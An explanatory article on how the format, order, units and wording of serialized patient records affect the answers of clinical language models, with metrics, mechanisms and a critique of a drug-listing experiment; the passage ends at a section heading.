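# How the format and wording of patient data change the answers of clinical language models

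## One patient record, many possible inputs

A clinical language model is a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, that hospital staff or patients use for medical work. Hospitals keep most of their information about a patient in an electronic health record (EHR), which contains coded fields, measurements and free-text notes. Because the model takes text as input, other software has to turn part of the record into text before the model can answer a question about the patient. There are many ways to do this. For example, a potassium result can reach the model as raw database output, a cell in a table, a phrase in a doctor's note or a remark in a patient's message.

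Each of these is an input representation, the form in which the facts reach the model. It includes format, order, units, abbreviations and wording. When two inputs state the same clinical facts, a correct answer to one is also correct for the other. But language models sometimes answer them differently, because they respond to the text rather than the facts it states.

Hospitals already run such systems at scale. Staff at Duke's health system used Scout, a search and summary tool, for 80,465 tasks on 37,002 patients' records in eleven months, according to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026). At Stanford, summaries made up 30% of the queries that clinicians typed into a similar tool, ChatEHR, and record review, such as checking whether a patient has had chemotherapy recently, made up another 28%, according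 to *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026). ChatEHR also screens patients automatically for hospice care or for transfer to another unit. Researchers test models on compiling medication lists and predicting risk. *EHRStruct* (Yang, Zhao and Shen, 2025), for example, had models predict death and disease from record tables. Triage and drafting replies to patients often start from the patient's own words.

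### From the record to the model

Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) describes how Stanford's team chose a source for retrieving patient data. The team began with the EHR's reporting database, which updates nightly and therefore lacks same-day results, such as a potassium level measured that afternoon. It then tried adding live messages and finally settled on FHIR, the common standard for exchanging health records between systems. FHIR data usually come as nested JSON, a notation of labelled fields inside brackets.

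A patient's record can run to as many as twenty million tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page, so a person or a program has to select what the model reads. At Stanford, users pick a date range and data sources from a menu before they type a question. Between May and July 2026, Duke replaced its users' option to search a patient's whole history with a two-year window. In other designs, the model selects the data itself. In *EHR-MCP*, for example, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) gave a model software tools to fetch data from a working hospital's records.

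Serialization turns the selected data into the string that the model reads. The software that does this, the serializer, can be ordinary code or another language model. *FHIR-RAG-MEDS* (2025) uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to rewrite FHIR JSON as a short medical summary for the prompt. If the small model leaves out a drug, that drug will be missing from every later step.

The prompt combines the serialized record with the hospital's standing instructions and a question. Users may type a new question or reuse a saved one, and Duke's users had saved 752 questions. If the record is too long for the chosen model, ChatEHR splits it into chunks and processes them in parallel. Stanford HAI describes separate model calls for medications, labs and procedures. With such a design, a high potassium result and the drug that might explain it can go to different calls.

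Several parties share control over this path. The EHR vendor (Epic, at both Stanford and Duke) determines what data its interfaces release and in what structure. Stanford and Duke wrote their own software for the steps between those interfaces and the model, while a hospital that buys a finished product leaves much of that work to the seller. The model vendor decides when to change or retire a version, and Shah and colleagues rerun each automated task's test set when that happens. Users choose the dates, the sources and the question, but not the serialization.

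### One patient, four inputs

Suppose a patient has a potassium of 5.8 mmol/L, which is above the usual range, and three drugs on file. Lisinopril and amlodipine are active, but the patient's doctor has stopped the third, spironolactone. Lisinopril and spironolactone can both raise potassium; amlodipine is not known to. If the question is which current drug could be contributing to the high potassium, the right answer is lisinopril.

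Without its identifiers, code numbers and administrative fields, the FHIR JSON looks roughly like this:

```json
[
  {"resourceType": "Observation",
   "code": {"text": "Potassium"},
   "effectiveDateTime": "2026-03-02",
   "valueQuantity": {"value": 5.8, "unit": "mmol/L"}},
  {"resourceType": "MedicationRequest", "status": "active",
   "medicationCodeableConcept": {"text": "Lisinopril 10 mg"},
   "dosageInstruction": [{"text": "once daily"}]},
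  {"resourceType": "MedicationRequest", "status": "stopped",
   "medicationCodeableConcept": {"text": "Spironolactone 25 mg"},
   "dosageInstruction": [{"text": "once daily"}]},
  {"resourceType": "MedicationRequest", "status": "active",
   "medicationCodeableConcept": {"text": "Amlodipine 5 mg"},
   "dosageInstruction": [{"text": "once daily"}]}
]
```

A table holds the same facts with far less punctuation:

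| Item | Result or dose | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium | 5.8 mmol/L | – | 2026-03-02 |
| Lisinopril | 10 mg once daily | active | – |
| Spironolactone | 25 mg once daily | stopped | – |
| Amlodipine | 5 mg once daily | active | – |

A clinician might write:

> Potassium 5.8 mmol/L on 2 March 2026. On lisinopril 10 mg and amlodipine 5 mg once daily. Spironolactone 25 mg once daily, stopped.

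And the patient might write:

> My blood test on 2 March 2026 showed potassium at 5.8 mmol/L. I'm on lisinopril 10 mg and amlodipine 5 mg, both once a day. My doctor stopped the spironolactone 25 mg I was taking once a day.

The JSON lists three drugs in entries with the same structure, and only one word in one field shows that the patient no longer takes one of them. In the message, the patient uses a whole sentence to say this.

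That message is also tidier than most. Real patients are more likely to write that their potassium was "a bit high", without giving the number. The FHIR status also describes a prescription, which can differ from what the patient says they take. Different versions of a record therefore need to be checked for equivalence. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) had a model produce 2,000 rewrites of medical exam questions, with strict instructions to preserve every clinical fact. They kept 1,761 after automated checks and a clinician's review.

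### Five kinds of change

The four inputs differ in several ways at once, and it helps to pull these apart.

- Format: the same entries appear as JSON, as table rows or as sentences.
- Order: spironolactone comes before amlodipine in the table and after it in the clinician's note.
- Units and abbreviations: "potassium 5.8 mmol/L" becomes "K 5.8 mEq/L". For potassium the number stays the same. For glucose it does not (5.5 mmol/L is about 99 mg/dL), so the conversion is one more place for an error.
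- Wording and tone: "spironolactone stopped" becomes "my doctor took me off the spironolactone", perhaps with some worry added.
- Selection of content: the serializer drops spironolactone because it is no longer active, or adds the laboratory's normal range for potassium.

Selection differs from the other choices because it changes which facts the model receives. Suppose a clinician asks whether the patient has ever taken spironolactone, but a two-year window excludes an old prescription for it. If the model reports no record of the drug, its answer is correct for the input but may mislead the clinician, and the window needs to be fixed. A test of invariance has to hold selection constant, or it will count sensible responses to new information as faults.

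Some experiments change more than one thing at a time. Pator (2026), in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, gave models the drug histories of 200 synthetic patients in four formats and asked for the active drugs. Some histories were too long as JSON, so Pator capped that format at 100 entries, while the other formats carried the full history. The cap removed no active drugs, so the right answer stayed the same, but the JSON versions of those histories left out some entries. Pator's narrative version also put the active drugs first, under a heading that labelled them as current. If a model does better on that version, the prose, the order or the heading could be the reason.

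Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty with vital signs in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* Their version in the style of real clinical notes differed from the JSON-like one in wording, abbreviations and units, and was about twice as long. They therefore added a controlled test in which they changed the abbreviations, units, order and separators in a fixed sentence.

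### Counting changed answers

Invariance means giving the same clinical answer to equivalent inputs, whether or not that answer is correct. A model that wrongly names spironolactone as the cause in all four versions of the example is still invariant.

The flip rate is the share of equivalent rewrites for which the model's answer differs from its answer to the original. In this example, the JSON is the original and the other three inputs are rewrites. If the model names lisinopril for the JSON, the table and the clinician's note but spironolactone for the patient's message, its answer has changed for one of the three rewrites, so the flip rate is 33%.

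Worst-case instability is the share of cases in which at least one equivalent form gets a correct answer and another gets a wrong one. Suppose a test covers ten patients with three rewrites each, and the model answers all ten originals correctly but gets three of the 30 rewrites wrong. The flip rate is 10%. Worst-case instability is also 10% if all three wrong answers concern the same patient, but 30% if they concern three different patients. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of diagnosis questions, Alkaeed and colleagues measured an average flip rate of 7% and a worst-case instability of 20%.

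Adding rewrites to a test can raise worst-case instability but never lower it, so a figure from ten rewrites per case is not comparable with one from three. Researchers also define "flip rate" in different ways. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of medical models that interpret images, counts a question as flipped if any paraphrase changes the answer. By that rule, the ten-patient test with flips on three patients has a flip rate of 30%, not 10%.

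An answer can flip even when the input stays the same, because many models choose their words partly at random. This is called re-run variation. If a model names lisinopril in 90% of runs and spironolactone in 10%, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). An 18% flip rate between JSON and table would then be no evidence that format matters. *Instability Floors* (2026), which audits clinical AI agents for bias, calls this baseline disagreement rate the instability floor.

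The baseline depends on the model and the question. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) put 50 clinical dilemmas to twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, ten times each. The median model was fairly consistent, with at least nine of its ten answers agreeing in 82% of cases. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compares repeating multiple-choice questions with reordering their options. GPT-6 Luna was the only model whose answers changed clearly more often with reordering than with repetition.

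When the answer is a list, right or wrong is too coarse, and researchers often use the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of listed items that are right, with recall, the share of right items that are listed:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The correct list of the example patient's current drugs is lisinopril and amlodipine. A model that adds spironolactone has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.80. A model that lists only amlodipine has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The second model makes an omission, meaning it leaves out a fact that the record contains. F1 penalizes the omission more heavily here, but it doesn't account for medical consequences. A clinician might worry more about the first list because it includes spironolactone, which was stopped and raises potassium.

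Another weakness of average scores is that accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 cases, first with the records as JSON and then as tables.

| | Right with table | Wrong with table |
|---|---|---|
| Right with JSON | 860 | 40 |
| Wrong with JSON | 40 | 60 |

The model gets 900 of the 1,000 cases right in each format, so its accuracy is 90% both times. Yet 40 cases went from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right, so correctness changed in 8% of cases. The flip rate may be higher, because the model may have given two different wrong answers in some of the 60 cases it got wrong both times. A hospital that switched formats and compared only the two accuracy figures would miss all of these changes.

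*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports ties like this between compressed models, which are copies shrunk to run on cheaper hardware, and their originals. Accuracy was exactly the same in 145 of 1,707 comparisons, but in 128 of those 145 the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. Exact ties are more likely to occur by chance in a test that small.

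In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) kept the model fixed and put thousands of meaningless made-up words in front of general exam and fact questions. With its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of four question sets. But on graduate-level science questions, its chance of answering a given question correctly shifted by an average of 4.9 points, up for some questions and down for others, after correcting for variation between re-runs.

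## Why equivalent inputs can produce different answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. First, a tokenizer splits the input into tokens, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers. The model's layers update these lists repeatedly, and the model uses the result to compute a probability for every possible next token. When a serializer writes a potassium result as a sentence rather than as JSON, the tokens change, and the final probabilities nearly always change too. Often the model still gives the same answer, because that answer still has the highest probability.

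### The margin model

Whether an answer flips depends on how far ahead it was and how far the new form pushes it back. Suppose that the model in the potassium example is choosing only between lisinopril, the right answer, and spironolactone. Its margin is the log-odds of lisinopril:

margin = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability of lisinopril. Suppose also that replacing the JSON with a table shifts the log-odds by 0.5 toward spironolactone.

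| Probability of lisinopril with JSON | Margin with JSON | Margin with table | Probability of lisinopril with table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | −0.30 | 43% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.44 | 92% |

If the software always picks the most probable answer, the answer changes only in the case where lisinopril starts at 55%. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, the share of runs that name lisinopril falls from 55% to 43%, a difference that takes many runs to detect.

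How large can the shift get? Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, derived an approximate upper limit. They treat an answer's log-probability as a smooth function of the model's internal state h, the list of numbers at a given layer. For a small change in wording,

|Δ log p| ≤ ‖∇ log p‖ × ‖Δh‖

The right-hand side multiplies how steeply the log-probability changes with the internal state by how far the rewording moves that state. A margin is the difference between two log-probabilities, so it can move by as much as the sum of their two limits. In Llama 3.2 3B, the states of equivalent prompts started close together and moved apart from layer to layer, and the limit rose with the distance between them. A high limit allows large shifts but does not show that they occur. Better evidence is that the model became less sensitive to wording when Liu and Chu forced the two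 states to be equal at a chosen layer. All their models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, which is very small by current standards.

If a format pushes the model toward one particular answer on every question, subtracting that push should make the answers more consistent across formats. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) tested such a correction, Batch Calibration, on eight small open models. The method averages each answer's log-probability over a batch of questions and subtracts that average from the answer's log-probability on each question. The gap between the best and worst formats shrank significantly in six of the eight models, which fits the margin model. But the correction assumes that the possible answers are about equally common, and its performance degraded more than that of the other methods when 90% of the questions had the same answer. That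 would be a problem in screening, where most patients don't have the condition.

Much of the effect of phrasing also depends on the question. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) trained and tested four models on several phrasings of each task. On average, 54% of the variability per question came from the interaction between phrasing and question, and a single phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every question. A hospital that picks the format with the highest average accuracy will therefore still have patients for whom another format would have worked better.

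Two other studies are relevant to the margin model but don't really test it. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) compared 132,000 prompt variants and reports that prompts with higher scores also varied less. Larger margins would produce this pattern, but so would a ceiling effect, since scores near the maximum have little room to vary. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied MedGemma 4B, a medical model that interprets images. The researchers chose 200 flip-prone question pairs by looking for margins near zero, so they assumed the margin model was correct.

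A hospital may not be able to judge the margin from a model's reported confidence and recheck only the doubtful answers, because many models are badly calibrated. A model might report 95% confidence on questions it gets right only 70% of the time. Training can also inflate confidence without making answers steadier. Suppose training doubles every log-odds figure in the table above. The 55% answer rises to 60% and the 95% answer to 99.7%, but the shift also doubles, from 0.5 to 1.0, so the same answer still flips.

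A sentence such as "I am 95% sure" is an even weaker guide, because the model generates it as text and it need not match any of the underlying probabilities. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, may give its answer a probability near 100% once the steps are there, even if another wording of the record would have led to different steps. Alkaeed and colleagues found only a weak link between changes in confidence and changed answers.

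### Where the shift comes from

Experiments support some of the possible reasons the answers change. Other reasons are inferred from how the models work and fit the clinical results, which is weaker evidence.

One of the better-supported explanations is the way models split text into tokens. A tokenizer may keep "potassium" whole but break "spironolactone" into several pieces, and a typo changes how a word is split. Liu and Chu compared three kinds of edit in Qwen1.5 4B and found that typos changed the model's internal state most and paraphrases least, with stray spaces, capitals and punctuation in between. They attribute this order to how much each edit disrupts the tokens.

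Tokenizers also split numbers and codes. Some cut digits into groups of up to three from the left, so 1250 becomes "125" and "0", while 1,250 becomes "1", a comma and "250". The model has to treat these as the same quantity. It may sometimes fail, but Liu and Chu put typos only into words, so their results don't show how much the splitting of lab values matters.

Order matters because, in most language models, the internal state at each token depends only on the text up to that point. In the JSON version of the example record, "stopped" comes before "Spironolactone", so the model can take the status into account as soon as it reaches the drug's name. In the table, the name comes first, so the model can connect the two only when it reaches the status. Liu and Chu found that rearranging the tokens of a prompt moved the internal state more than replacing a word with a synonym did. This is direct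 evidence that order can matter, but it doesn't show that reordering always changes answers, and Nguyen and colleagues saw almost no effect when they reordered vital signs within a sentence.

Models also do worse on inputs whose form was rare in their training data. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), researchers inserted, deleted or altered between 5% and 30% of a query. The accuracy of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B fell steadily from 100% on unaltered queries to nearly zero at 30%, and insertions usually did the most damage. Deleting or altering that much of a query can remove information, so the results at the upper end don't test format alone. Still, the decline at lower levels suggests that an unusual export from a hospital system could lower accuracy even when it is complete.

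Sadrieh found that phrasings interfere with each other when a model is trained on many of them to make its answers more consistent. For 57% of the trainable parameters, at least two phrasings pushed the value in opposite directions. Standard training averages these changes, which cancelled about a fifth of the total adjustment. Two methods that resolve these conflicts nearly halved the variation per question in fully retrained models, with little loss of accuracy.

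There is less evidence for binding, the step in which a model links a value to its field. In "potassium 5.8 mmol/L", both the label and the unit indicate what 5.8 measures. In "K 5.8", only one letter does, and in a row of bare numbers the model must infer this from position. Nguyen and colleagues found more errors when they abbreviated labels and removed units, and they suggest lost binding as a plausible explanation. They didn't test this explanation, for example by checking whether the model had assigned values to the wrong vital signs.

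Long inputs add a problem of distance. To use an earlier fact, the model relies on attention, which gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights sum to 1. In a simplified case, suppose the relevant entry scores 5 points higher than each of n irrelevant ones. Its weight is then

e⁵ / (e⁵ + n)

which is 60% with 100 irrelevant entries and 13% with 1,000. A verbose format puts more tokens between a high potassium result and the drug that might explain it, and more of those tokens compete for attention. Real models have many attention units and can learn sharper scores than this, so the arithmetic shows how length could hurt, not that it caused any particular wrong answer.

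Raw records often contain a numeric code where a clinician would write a name. In LOINC, a standard list of laboratory tests, the code for potassium in serum or plasma is 2823-3. If the serializer passes on only the code, the model has to link it to potassium before it can interpret the result. A model might fail at this step even if it can answer detailed questions about potassium. A tester could check by submitting the same record once with codes and once with names.

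Truncation can explain different answers without any assumptions about how the model works. Suppose a drug entry takes 60 tokens as JSON and 15 as a table row, and the software allows 6,000 tokens for drugs. The JSON version holds 100 entries and the table 400, so an older prescription may reach the model only in the table. Like the two-year window, truncation changes which content the model receives, so a different answer doesn't indicate a fault in the model.

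### From FormatSpread to newer models

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, the best-known method for measuring format effects. It uses a set of rules to generate equivalent prompt formats by varying separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. For example, "Passage: … Answer: …" might become "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …", while the passage itself stays the same. The spread is the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst.

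The study covered 53 general classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five worked examples in each prompt. Across several Llama 2 and Falcon models, ten random formats per task gave a median spread of 7.5 percentage points and a maximum of 76, for Llama 2 13B. On a task about classifying stereotypes, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 4% to 83%. With GPT-3.5 and a search over 320 formats, the median spread was 6.4 points and the maximum 56.

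Sclar and colleagues also found these effects very hard to predict. When they made two small changes to a format in a row, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, as expected by chance. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. Yet a simple classifier using Llama 2 7B's internal state just before it answered correctly identified which of ten formats the prompt had used in at least 98% of cases.

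FormatSpread varied the template around a question rather than the data in it, so its numbers don't apply directly to patient records. Some of the sensitivity it measured may also come from the worked examples in the prompts. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between such examples can shift accuracy by 30 points.

Seleznyov and colleagues repeated the measurement in 2025 with similar formats and tasks. On ten tasks, the average spread was 16 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. So the effect had shrunk a lot in large models, although it still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Asking the same question in several formats and taking the majority answer reduced the averages further, to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3 and 1.8 for GPT-4.1.

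Typos and other damage to words have proved harder to overcome. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice test sets. They checked samples of the altered questions and found that 99.8% kept all the crucial information. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful change of each kind. Padding means extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt.

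| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

The larger models handle padding much better than Llama 3.1 8B does, but damaged words only slightly better. These figures overstate the typical effect because Romanou and colleagues picked the worst change in each group. They also ran each test only once, so they couldn't separate the effect of the changes from variation between runs.

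It is not clear whether reasoning makes models less sensitive to wording. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step in Brittlebench, its average loss from three kinds of word-level damage fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points, although its overall accuracy improved. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger loss with reasoning. Keyboard typos lowered GPT-5.4's score by an average of 14.7 points with its thinking mode on and about 9 with it off. Some of that gap could be chance, since there were only 100 questions per task, and the tasks differed from those in Brittlebench. Neither result justifies assuming that a reasoning model will be unaffected by errors in a patient's message.

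### How much is an artifact of scoring?

These accuracy figures depend on how software decides whether an answer is correct. One common method searches the model's output for the expected string. Another compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, without using its written output. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that both methods exaggerate format effects because they can mark an answer wrong when a human reader would accept it.

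Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, shows that scoring answers by string matching can produce very misleading accuracy figures. Mehta kept the questions the same and varied the requested output format. When told to answer in JSON, Phi-4 began 85% of its outputs with the marks that programmers put around code. The scoring software could read only 2.8% of the outputs, and measured accuracy was 0.7%. Across four models and seven question sets, most of the differences in accuracy corresponded to whether the software could read the answer. Mehta also capped outputs at 24 tokens, which would cut off many answers that begin with reasoning. In a hospital, an unreadable output can still break the software that receives it, but it does not necessarily mean that the clinical answer has changed.

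Comparing answers by their probabilities favors short and common phrases, whether or not they are right, because a phrase's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports answers that changed when researchers reworded the options. In one case, two nearly identical wordings had log-probabilities of −8.2 and −8.1, so a slight shift could reverse their order.

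Hua and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with twelve prompt templates on six question sets. On one set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when they compared option probabilities. The standard deviation was 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers instead, it fell to 0.5 points. (They also give a range of 17 points for the judged answers, but with twelve templates that standard deviation allows a range of about 2.5 at most.)

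The scoring method doesn't always affect measured variation in the same direction. Seleznyov and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B's results varied about ten times as much when they matched its written answers as when they compared option probabilities. Rigid matching may explain part of the difference, since it would mark a correct answer in an unexpected form as wrong.

Hua and colleagues are probably right that scoring explains much of the large variation in average accuracy, at least in small models. Judging by their own data, though, it doesn't seem to explain the changes in individual answers. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each set under all twelve templates. The answers were all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions, so worst-case instability was 27% even with human scoring, though Hua and colleagues present the result as evidence of stability. They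 had the models take the most probable token at every step, so re-run variation should account for little of this instability. In Zhang and colleagues' GPT-5.5 results, averages also stayed steady while individual answers changed.

The results by question set also fit the margin model. Gemma 2 9B's correctness varied across templates on 14% of the school science questions, most of which it answers correctly, and on 48% of a set of graduate-level science questions. Harder questions should have smaller margins, so the same change of template flips more answers. Stronger models may also become sensitive to format when questions are hard enough. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 5.3 points lower on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, when it had to answer in a structured format. That experiment changed the output format rather than the input, but the result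 is a reason to test a clinical model on difficult cases as well as routine ones.

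## Experiments that change the format of the record

FormatSpread and the tests that followed it varied the template around a question. Varying the format of the record itself is harder, because a new format tends to change other things too, such as the record's length or the order of its contents. In several experiments on patient records, these other changes could account for much of the reported effect.

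### Listing a patient's current drugs

Pator's experiment with drug histories involves a choice of format that any hospital faces when it sends FHIR data to a model. The 200 records came from Synthea, a program that simulates patients. Each patient had at least ten years of prescriptions and between 1 and 16 active drugs, with a median of five. Synthea creates a new entry for every refill, so a patient on a few drugs can have hundreds of entries.

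Besides the JSON and the narrative, Pator tested a table and a timeline, which both listed every prescription from oldest to newest with its status on the same line. In the prompt, Pator explained which statuses count as active and asked for a list of drug names exactly as they appear in the data. The scoring software counted only exact matches and gave zero to any output it couldn't read as a list. Pator ran each input once on each of five open models, 4,000 runs in all, and had the models choose the most probable token at every step.

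One of the five models, BioMistral 7B, had extra training on medical papers. It mostly produced garbled text or repeated its instructions, and it scored zero on every patient, so its results can't be used to compare formats. The table shows the mean F1 of the other four, with the number of perfect lists out of 200 in brackets. The number in a model's name is its parameter count in billions, a rough measure of size, except for Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion.

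| Model | JSON | Table | Narrative | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.636 (75) | 0.683 (64) | 0.701 (66) | 0.644 (61) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.725 (87) | 0.875 (122) | 0.915 (153) | 0.859 (112) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.918 (138) | 0.925 (147) | 0.947 (173) | 0.923 (144) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.996 (196) | 0.987 (194) | 0.985 (197) | 0.874 (174) |

Pator recommends the narrative for models of up to 8 billion parameters and JSON for those of 70 billion or more.

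The evidence for the narrative format comes mainly from Mistral 7B, which scored 19 points higher with it than with JSON. Writing the record in sentences may have had little to do with that gain. The serializer had already sorted the prescriptions by status and listed the active drugs first under their own heading, so the model only had to copy that list to answer the question. A hospital could get the same benefit in any format by filtering the drugs with ordinary code.

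The table had no such heading, and Mistral still scored 15 points higher on it than on JSON, so something else made the JSON difficult for this model. In 13 cases, the JSON prompt was longer than the 32,000 tokens that Mistral can normally handle. Those cases could explain at most 6.5 of the 15 points, if Mistral got all of them completely wrong as JSON and completely right as a table. The rest could come from the nested punctuation, the greater length, the order of the entries or a sentence about missing doses that Pator added to the prompt for every format except JSON. The cap of 100 entries probably raised the JSON score, since it removed old prescriptions that the model would otherwise have had to rule out.

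The narrative raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 by only 3 points, but the number of patients with a perfect list rose from 138 to 173. The second figure is more useful if a clinician needs the whole list to be right.

Phi-3.5-mini's mean F1 was 6.5 points higher with the narrative than with JSON, yet it produced fewer perfect lists. The scoring software couldn't read 33 of its outputs for JSON and 7 for the narrative, and counted each as zero. Among the readable outputs, mean F1 works out at about 0.76 for JSON and 0.73 for the narrative, but these figures cover slightly different patients, so the gap between them means little. The narrative seems to have helped Phi produce valid lists more often, without making them more accurate. Excluding unreadable outputs barely changes Mistral's scores, which become 0.77 for JSON and 0.94 for the narrative.

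With Llama 3.3 70B, JSON scored 0.996 and the narrative scored 0.985. The narrative's whole shortfall came from three unreadable outputs, since the other 197 of its 200 lists were perfect. With JSON, every output was readable, but four lists left out at least one active drug. One possible cause is truncation, because Pator ran this model with a limit of 32,000 tokens and some of the JSON prompts may have exceeded it. A hospital might well prefer three outputs that visibly fail to four lists that look complete but are missing drugs. Pator's significance test found no difference between the two formats for this model, so there is very little evidence for the advice to use JSON for large models.

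### The timeline's zero scores

Llama 3.3 70B's score of 0.874 on the timeline is the strangest of the results. The model made 174 perfect lists and scored zero on 25 patients, with almost no scores in between. Pator suggests that it had trouble reasoning about time. That seems unlikely, because every line of the timeline gives the drug's status, so the model doesn't need to infer it from the dates. The table format had the same order and statuses, and the model made 194 perfect lists from it.

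The exact matching is a more likely explanation. The timeline put each drug's name and its code from RxNorm, a standard catalogue of drugs, in the same field, with the code in brackets after the name. If the model returned "lisinopril 10 MG Oral Tablet (RxNorm: 314076)", the software compared this with the name alone and counted one wrong drug and one missing drug. Pator inspected the 73 items the software had marked wrong and found that most were correct drugs whose names differed in this way.

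All 73 items marked as wrong belonged to the 25 patients who scored zero. Mean precision on the timeline was 0.8750, or 175/200, so precision must have been perfect for the other 175 patients. Two of the 25 had unreadable outputs. For most of the remaining 23, the model probably copied the code along with each name and got no credit for otherwise correct lists. If all 23 lists were correct, the timeline's mean F1 would be 0.989, about the same as for the other formats.

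Including the code was reasonable, because the model had been told to copy names exactly as they appear and the name and code shared a field. In the table and the JSON, the code had its own field. In the narrative, the code also followed the name, but a comma and a date came after the code, which may have made it clearer where the name ended. The format changed the output, but most likely not which drugs the model identified as active. In a real system, a program that matches drugs by name could drop all of them, while a clinician would hardly notice the codes.

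Pator has published the code and results, so the explanation is easy to check by removing the codes and scoring the lists again.

### Missing drugs and extra drugs

Pator reports that models left out active drugs more often than they added drugs that didn't belong, citing higher mean precision than mean recall in all 20 combinations of model and format. Precision was actually higher in 15 and equal to recall in five. In four of those ties, BioMistral scored zero on both measures, so the claim holds in 15 of the 16 combinations where the model worked.

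Unreadable outputs distort these figures too, because they count as zero for both precision and recall. Phi's mean precision on JSON was 0.73, which Pator takes to mean that about 27% of the items Phi listed were wrong. Without the 33 unreadable outputs, mean precision is about 0.87, so the share of wrong items is closer to 13%. The same correction gives Mistral a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.71 on JSON, compared with a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.93 on the narrative. So the narrative helped Mistral mainly by reducing omissions.

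Some of the extra drugs a model lists may be in the record, while others are invented. If a model adds spironolactone to the example patient's current drugs, it has mistaken the status of a drug that is in the record. If it adds warfarin, which appears nowhere in the record, it has made the drug up. The scoring software treated both errors, and correct drugs whose names didn't match exactly, the same way. Pator calls both errors hallucinations, but not the naming differences. The experiment supports the view that omissions were more common than additions, but it can't show how often the models invented drugs.

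The smaller models had the lowest recall for patients taking many drugs. Mistral's recall fell from 0.96 for patients with one active drug to 0.24 for patients with eleven, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell to roughly 0.80 for those with ten or more. Llama 3.3 70B's recall stayed close to perfect for patients with up to 16. The median patient had five active drugs, so there were probably few patients at the top of the range, and the exact figures there are uncertain. Some of the missed drugs were very common. With JSON, Mistral missed hydrochlorothiazide, a standard blood pressure drug, in 34 of the 53 patients who were taking it. Drugs with long names were also more likely to be missed. With the narrative, 37% of the drugs Mistral missed had names of more than 50 characters, compared with 22% of the drugs it listed correctly.

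Pator found no decline in recall with longer histories and concludes that the bottleneck is writing out a long list, not reading a long record. The evidence that reading is not a bottleneck is weak, because the comparison used each model's best format. For the smaller models, this was the narrative, which put the active drugs at the top however long the history was. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was JSON, which was capped at 100 entries. Neither format could show much about how well a model finds a few active drugs in a long record. The table or the timeline would have been a better test.

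Reviewers who respond to the omission finding by checking the model's list only for missing drugs would overlook the wrong drugs that several combinations added. This approach is riskier with real records. Synthea's status field is correct by definition, but a real record may list a prescription as active months after the patient stopped taking the drug.

### Calculations on record tables

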